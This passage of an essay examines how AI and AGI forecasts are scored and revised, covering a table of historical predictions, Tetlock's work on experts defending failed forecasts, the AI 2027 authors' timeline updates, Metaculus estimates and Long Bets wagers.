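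More importantly, the rule doesn't account for how close the failures came. By 1990, no computer had become chess champion in the 33 years since Simon's address, so the rule gave a 10/44, or 23%, chance that one would in the next ten years. Machines had recently beaten grandmasters, which was much better evidence than the number of years without a champion, and Kurzweil's forecast came true.

We can combine such evidence with the 4% by using odds. The 4% is 3/74, or odds of 3 to 71. Suppose AI systems as capable as today's are ten times as likely to exist if AGI is less than three years away as if it is further off. The odds then become 30 to 71, a probability of about 30%. A ratio of two instead of ten would give about 8%, and a ratio of about 24 would give an even chance. Hassabis and Marcus presumably disagree about this ratio, and counting failed predictions can't settle their disagreement.

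## Why these predictions are hard to score and easy to revise

The best-known forecasts went wrong, or right, in different ways, and counting the years without AGI hides those differences. For claims that no machine has yet fulfilled, this table gives the delay up to 2026.

| Claim | Made | Deadline | Outcome | Years late or early | Main obstacle to scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turing: a machine fools questioners 30% of the time | 1950 | About 2000 | 2025 | 25 late | How hard the questioners try |
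| Dostert: translation in important areas of several languages | 1954 | 1959 | Between 1977 and 1997 | 18–38 late | Which areas are "important" |
| Simon and Newell: a computer is chess champion | 1957 | 1967 | 1997 | 30 late | Computers can't hold the title |
| Simon: machines can do any work a man can | 1960 | 1980 or 1985 | Not yet | Over 40 late | "Any" covers every job |
| Good: an ultraintelligent machine | 1965 | 2000 | Not yet | Over 25 late | No test for "every" intellectual activity |
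| Minsky: AI "substantially solved" | 1967 | About 1992–1997 | Not yet | About 30 late | What "substantially" means |
| McCarthy and Michie: a program beats David Levy | 1968 | 1978 | 1989 | 11 late | None |
| JIPDEC: Fifth Generation computers | 1981 | 1990s | Speed reached, most other goals missed | Varies by goal | Many goals in one plan |
| Kurzweil: a computer is chess champion | 1990 | 2000 | 1997 | 3 early | Computers can't hold the title |
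| Hut: Go may take a hundred years | 1997 | 2097 | 2016 | 81 early | "May" fits almost any date |
| Brin: ordinary people experience self-driving cars | 2012 | 2017 | 2020 | 3 late | Whether a car with an employee at the wheel counts |
| Hinton: AI does better than radiologists | 2016 | 2021 or 2026 | Only on some tests | Up to 5 late | Reading scans or the whole job |
| Kurzweil: a computer passes the Turing test | 1999 | 2029 | Open | – | Gaps in the rules of his bet |
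| Kurzweil: AGI | 2024 wording | 2029 | Open | – | No test for "any cognitive task" |

None of these forecasters gave a numerical probability. Only the forecasts about Levy and the Turing test had agreed terms for judging them, because someone had bet against them. Machines usually took longer than the forecaster expected. The exceptions were Go and Kurzweil's chess forecast.

The actual wait was about one and a half times the predicted one for Turing and Brin, twice for Levy's opponents, four times for Simon and Newell, and between five and nine times for Dostert. These are also the easier cases, since most concern a game, a short conversation or a taxi ride. Claims about general intelligence have no such ratio yet, so anyone who corrects an AGI forecast by the usual delay is relying on delays observed for much simpler events.

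### Obstacles to scoring

Minsky's forecast has no agreed test. People could disagree about whether AI is now "substantially solved", citing language models on one side and robots' difficulty with folding laundry on the other, and nothing Minsky wrote would settle the argument.

Other forecasts pack several claims into one sentence, as when Kurzweil predicted computers the size of rings, pins, credit cards and books. If each of four independent claims has an 80% chance of coming true, the chance that all four do is 0.8⁴, or about 41%. If every part must be true for a forecast to count as correct, forecasters who give more detail are therefore more likely to be marked wrong. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) accepted this risk in *AI 2027*, a scenario of how AI might develop over the following years. They called most claims about the future "frustratingly vague" and chose to be concrete,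 although this meant describing only one of many possible futures.

Minsky wrote that he was "convinced" but gave no probability, so readers have to guess how sure he was. Such guesses differ widely. In 1951 Sherman Kent, an analyst at the CIA, asked colleagues what odds they had meant when they jointly wrote of a "serious possibility" that the Soviet bloc would attack Yugoslavia. Their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

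A judge may also have a stake in the result, as Kurzweil did when he gave himself 86%, or be generous to a friend. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Scott Alexander wrote that his co-author Daniel Kokotajlo "got it all right" in a 2021 forecast of the next five years. He immediately took back the "all" and listed some errors: AI had beaten people at the board game Diplomacy in 2022, not in 2025 as predicted, and the expected rise in AI propaganda had not happened.

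Finally, the quotation may be wrong. Boys Who Cried AI, an online archive of failed AGI forecasts, quotes Kurzweil's 1999 book as predicting that in 2019 "Computers routinely pass the Turing Test", and marks this as incorrect. The book gives that prediction for 2029. For 2019 Kurzweil predicted only "prevalent reports" of computers passing, in tests that were not rigorous. This had come true by 2014, when the organisers of a contest announced that Eugene Goostman had passed. The archive therefore records a failure for 2019 although Kurzweil's actual prediction for that year came true, and it treats as settled a prediction that still has three years to run. It also quotes him as predicting that a $1,000 computer would match the brain in 2019, while the book's chapter on that year gives $4,000. The difference doesn't change the verdict, because four of that year's $1,000 graphics cards would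 still have fallen well short.

### The AI effect and the lowered bar

People tend to stop counting a task as intelligence once a machine can do it. The computer scientist Larry Tesler summed up this habit, known as the AI effect, around 1970 by defining intelligence as whatever machines haven't done yet. Chess is the standard example. In a review of Kurzweil's 1999 book, the philosopher John Searle wrote that Kasparov had been "quite literally, playing chess", while Deep Blue did "nothing remotely like it" and only manipulated symbols that meant nothing to it. Kurzweil answered that no single neuron understands chess either.

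People can have a good reason to think less of a task after a machine has done it. Simon and Newell had expected a champion chess program to think like a person. Deep Blue didn't, so people learned that strong chess doesn't require general intelligence, and it would be odd to keep treating chess as proof of it. This doesn't affect how the 1957 forecast should be scored, because it predicted only that a program would become champion. The AI effect is a bigger problem for forecasts of AGI, because a critic can drop each task from the definition as soon as a machine masters it and never have to admit that AGI has arrived.

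Enthusiasts can do the opposite and lower the standard until a machine meets it. *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* (Voss, 2026) quotes Gary Marcus as saying that some people who call AGI imminent are "deliberately lowering the bar". Jensen Huang's announcement in March that AGI had arrived seems to be an example, since the definition he accepted required only a company worth $1 billion.

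Even when a prediction names a published test, people can disagree about whether it came true. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles for AI systems, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard software that the organisers use to compare models, and 99.9% with software adapted to OpenAI's model. According to Voss, OpenAI led with the higher figure. If somebody had predicted that AI would reach 90% by the end of 2026, whether they were right would depend on which software counted, a detail they had probably never considered.

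Some of the disagreement is in good faith. According to Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*, Henry Papadatos, who runs the French organisation SaferAI, says the term AGI made sense when AGI was far off and AI systems could only play chess or Go. He thinks it means less now that systems are fairly general.

### How experts defend a failed forecast

The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected forecasts on politics and economics from 284 experts over about two decades and described them in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). When he went back to experts whose forecasts had failed, few concluded that they had misunderstood the subject. Some who had expected the Soviet Communist Party to stay in power pointed out that the hardliners' coup of August 1991 had nearly succeeded. Others said that they had been wrong only about the date, or that an unforeseeable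 shock had intervened.

Tetlock accepted that any of these defences can be correct, but he was suspicious because experts used them so unevenly. Those who had been wrong often said they had almost been right, but those who had been right rarely said they had almost been wrong. He had also asked experts beforehand how much each outcome would change their beliefs, and those who turned out to be wrong changed them less than they had said they would.

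AI forecasters make similar moves. The simplest is to give a later date. Luu points out that Kurzweil wrote in 2001 that within ten years medicine would add more than a year to remaining life expectancy every year, and that by 2016 he expected this in 2029. Over those 15 years, his predicted date moved 18 years later. It has moved more slowly since then. In April 2026, he expected deaths from ageing to end after 2032.

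A forecaster can also change the event. The stated purpose of the Fifth Generation project once included computers that would learn "just like ours", but by the end it was fast parallel logic. Kurzweil instead made his 2029 prediction harder to meet by changing the event from a typed conversation to AGI. Another defence is that the forecast was nearly right. In Kurzweil's film, the machine passes the test in 2033, four years late, and Simon said he was off by a factor of four.

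Finally, a forecaster can defend a missed prediction by saying that one of its conditions was not met. The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, decided in August 2026 that its forecasts would from then on assume progress "as fast as is technically feasible." If governments or companies deliberately slow AI down, a milestone that arrives late won't refute these forecasts. The condition is reasonable, and the project announced it before any deadline had passed. A forecaster who added it afterwards would deserve much less credit.

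A forecaster who updates honestly leaves the old forecast on the record as a miss, explains which evidence changed their mind, and gives a new number that later evidence could raise or lower. Forecasters are evading when they keep the same belief and change only what would count against it.

### When a receding date is reasonable

A forecaster who always says "twenty years" looks evasive, but a consistent belief can produce the same pattern. Suppose that AGI has a 3.4% chance of arriving in any given year, whatever has happened before. The median date is the point at which the chance that it has still not arrived falls to a half:

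(1 − 0.034)ⁿ = ½, so *n* = ln ½ / ln 0.966 ≈ 20 years

In 2006, a forecaster who always expects an AI milestone in twenty years predicts 2026. If the milestone hasn't arrived by then, the same method gives 2046. The predicted date has moved by twenty years, although the forecaster hasn't changed their mind about anything.

Each year without AGI slightly lowers a forecaster's probability that it will arrive by a fixed date. Suppose that in 2026 a forecaster gives a 50% chance of AGI within twenty years. If it hasn't arrived a year later, they give 48% for the same deadline. The 3.4% chance that AGI would arrive during that year, raising the figure to 100%, balances this small fall. So the median date usually moves later, even though the forecast has no bias.

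If the forecaster doesn't know the yearly chance of success and has to estimate it from past failures, the predicted date recedes faster. Under Laplace's rule, 70 years without success put the median date 71 years away, and each further year without success moves that date two years later.

This defence works only for people who admit to being very uncertain. A constant annual chance of 3.4% implies a 10% chance of AGI within about three years and a 10% chance that it takes more than 66. Someone who said "certainly within twenty years" held a different belief, which twenty years without AGI would refute. The defence also doesn't work for Kurzweil's life expectancy dates, because he took them from a curve that was supposed to reach a particular level at a particular time.

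### The authors of *AI 2027*

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who helped mark Kurzweil's predictions for 2019, and Eli Lifland, a professional forecaster, have published many dated revisions of their forecasts. In their scenario, AI systems took over AI research during 2027. In a note added in November 2025, they and their co-authors wrote that 2027 was the single most likely year, and that their medians were "somewhat longer".

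The most likely year and the median can differ. Suppose a forecaster gives 5% to 2026, 20% to 2027, 15% to 2028 and 10% to 2029, and spreads the other half thinly over the following decades. The most likely year is 2027, but the median, the date by which the total reaches 50%, is the end of 2029. Kokotajlo's median had already moved from 2027 to 2028 before the scenario appeared. He and his colleagues considered shifting the story by a year, but decided that this would take a lot of time and not change its implications.

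The authors define AGI as an AI at least as good as the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, which is stricter than Kurzweil's "educated human". They also forecast an "automated coder", the point at which an AI company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming. The medians below come from AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) and Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*:

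| Date of forecast | AGI, Kokotajlo | AGI, Lifland | Automated coder, Kokotajlo | Automated coder, Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of 2025 | 2027 | 2032 | – | – |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 | – | – |
| Summer 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 | – | – |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 | – | – |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
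| August 2026 | – | – | November 2027 | January 2030 |

Kokotajlo's median for AGI moved more than three years later during 2025. If he had assumed a constant yearly chance of AGI, it would have moved by only one year, so the passage of time alone doesn't explain the change. He wrote that events were going somewhat more slowly than in the scenario. In July, Lifland also moved his date later, partly because of corrections to the group's model.

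In April 2026 both men moved their dates about a year and a half earlier. New measurements from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, suggested that the length of programming task AI could handle was doubling every four months or so, instead of every five and a half. Kokotajlo also made a change that relied more on personal judgement. Because a new model had impressed him, he lowered the length of task he thought an automated coder would need to manage from three years of human work to one. At one doubling every four months, this alone brings his date about six months closer.

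The largest revision came in November, when METR estimated that the AI company Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as the historical rate, and guessed that AI had caused most of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) took this to mean that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, the chance of such a speed-up by November was under 4% even in their most aggressive model. They now think an AI able to replace a company's human researchers will probably arrive in 2027, and give a 35–65% chance of AI that can automate all white-collar work before 2028.

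On the whole, this looks like honest updating. The forecasters gave reasons, moved their dates in both directions and published the figure that shows how badly the evidence had surprised them. In 2025 they moved their dates later, even though this made their call for companies to slow down less urgent.

However, their revisions tend to go in the same direction several times in a row. Lifland moved his AGI date earlier five times between 2021 and April 2025, which suggests that each step was too small. He then moved it later. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi similarly complains that people should have made many of the November revisions months earlier. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at a little under 50%. The forecasters' latest dates now assume maximum speed, which also makes them hard to compare with the older ones.

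Lifland's forecast for the automated coder is harder to prove wrong than Kokotajlo's. In August, Lifland's middle 80% range ran from June 2027 to October 2070, so the automated coder could arrive decades from now and still fall within it. Kokotajlo's range ended in April 2030. If companies still need their programmers then and nobody has deliberately slowed AI, he will have been wrong about something he considered 90% likely.

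Press reports have made these revisions look larger than they were. Kokotajlo's median date for AGI had moved from 2028 to December 2030, but Voss wrote in October 2026 that it had moved from 2027 to 2034 that January. 2027 was a most likely year, not a median, and 2034 was a date for superintelligence, apparently taken from a website that showed Lifland's assumptions by default, not Kokotajlo's. By October, Kokotajlo had also published two further updates with earlier dates.

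### The crowd on Metaculus

The forecasting site Metaculus combines many people's estimates. In 2020, its forecasters put AGI about fifty years away, around 2070, according to TechBullion's *AGI Predictions Have Compressed from 2060 to 2033 in Six Years* (2026). By early 2026, they gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2033. The 2020 figure is only a rough guide, because the same article misstates the date from the 2023 survey of AI researchers by seven years. But the Metaculus forecasts moved in the same direction as the surveys, and by more.

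A crowd's forecast can also change because different people have joined the crowd. The move from 2070 to 2033 reflects a change in opinion, but we can't tell whether the nearer date is more accurate until there is an outcome to compare it with.

The 2026 figures imply a roughly constant yearly chance of AGI. A 25% chance by the end of 2029 works out to about 7% a year over four years, and a 50% chance by the end of 2033 works out to about 8% a year over eight. If 2029 ends without AGI and the forecasters learn nothing else, they should move their median to about 2037. That change would be consistent with the 2026 figures, though critics will probably say that the date is receding again.

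### Remedies, and where they fail

The most obvious remedy is to set the criteria in advance. Since it opened in 2002, Long Bets, the site that holds Kurzweil's wager with Kapor, has required agreed wording and a result that is either a win or a loss. If the two sides disagree about the outcome, the organisers decide. *Wanna Bet?* (Baer, Baker et al., 2002) lists the first bets. Some are easy to score, such as the bet that by 2010 more than half of all books sold worldwide would be printed on demand in shops. But nobody will live long enough to check the bet that the universe will eventually stop expanding.

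Fixed wording can also produce a verdict that doesn't match what people cared about. The Turing test bet has gaps despite careful work on its rules, and more exact rules would have made it easier for a clever entrant to design a machine that satisfied only the rules. Alexander complains in Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that people on prediction markets are constantly "gaming resolution criteria".

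Probabilities show how confident a forecaster is. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, Alexander defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and gives it a 25% chance of arriving by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. At the end of 2027, the first forecast will get a Brier score of 0.06 if AGI hasn't arrived and 0.56 if it has (lower is better). But someone will still have to judge whether an AI is intelligent enough to do 90% of those jobs. Counting the jobs AI actually does won't settle the question, because he gives only a 50% chance that AI will do half of them within ten years of becoming able to do 90%.

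Bets reveal less about probabilities than one might expect. Long Bets allows only even odds, so a bettor who is 55% sure looks the same as one who is 99% sure. There is also a cost in locking the money away. Gwern, in *Long Bets as Charitable Giving Opportunity*, assumes that the stakes grow by 3% a year and would have grown by 7% in the stock market. To do better for charity than the market over *t* years, a bettor's chance of winning, *p*, must satisfy

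2*p* × 1.03ᵗ > 1.07ᵗ

For a bet to be an efficient way to give money away, the probability of winning, *p*, has to exceed 54% over two years and 140% over the 27 years of Kurzweil's bet. A probability can't exceed 100%, so neither man can have entered the bet for that reason. Public bets also don't seem to deter overconfidence. Gwern found in 2017 that false predictions outnumbered true ones by more than three to one among the expired predictions on Long Bets.

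Probabilities from skilled forecasters help most when the event is near. In a 2015 study, the best forecasters looking 300 days ahead could tell which events would happen as reliably as ordinary forecasters looking 60 days ahead, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. That is a large advantage, but 300 days is much shorter than the thirty years between Kurzweil's 1999 book and 2029.

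Forecasters who mark their own predictions may be tempted to be generous, so Brooks's long scorecard would benefit from an outside judge. But outside judges may know less than the forecaster, as the reports on Kokotajlo show, and they choose which predictions to mark. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five forecasts by September and marked one as a hit, the mathematical olympiad gold medal. The site picks the "loudest" predictions, so its 20% hit rate doesn't show how accurate forecasts are in general. One of the four misses was Sam Altman's forecast that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025. Another judge could have marked it differently, because companies were using agents to write software that year.

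Interim markers let people check a long forecast before its deadline, but the result depends on which markers they choose. Kokotajlo and his colleagues compare their scenario with real events, which they found in April 2026 were moving at about 65% of the scenario's pace. In August they put the figure at 70–90%. Second Thoughts, a blog, objected that the 65% mostly reflected measures such as benchmark scores and data-centre construction. Kokotajlo and his colleagues themselves estimated that AI's speed-up of research was only 17% of what they had predicted for that point. They also dropped some older predictions from the comparison for the August figure.

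A marker may also have little to do with the event that matters. Lenat wrote roughly as many common-sense statements for Cyc as he had planned, and on time, but Cyc still couldn't learn by reading.
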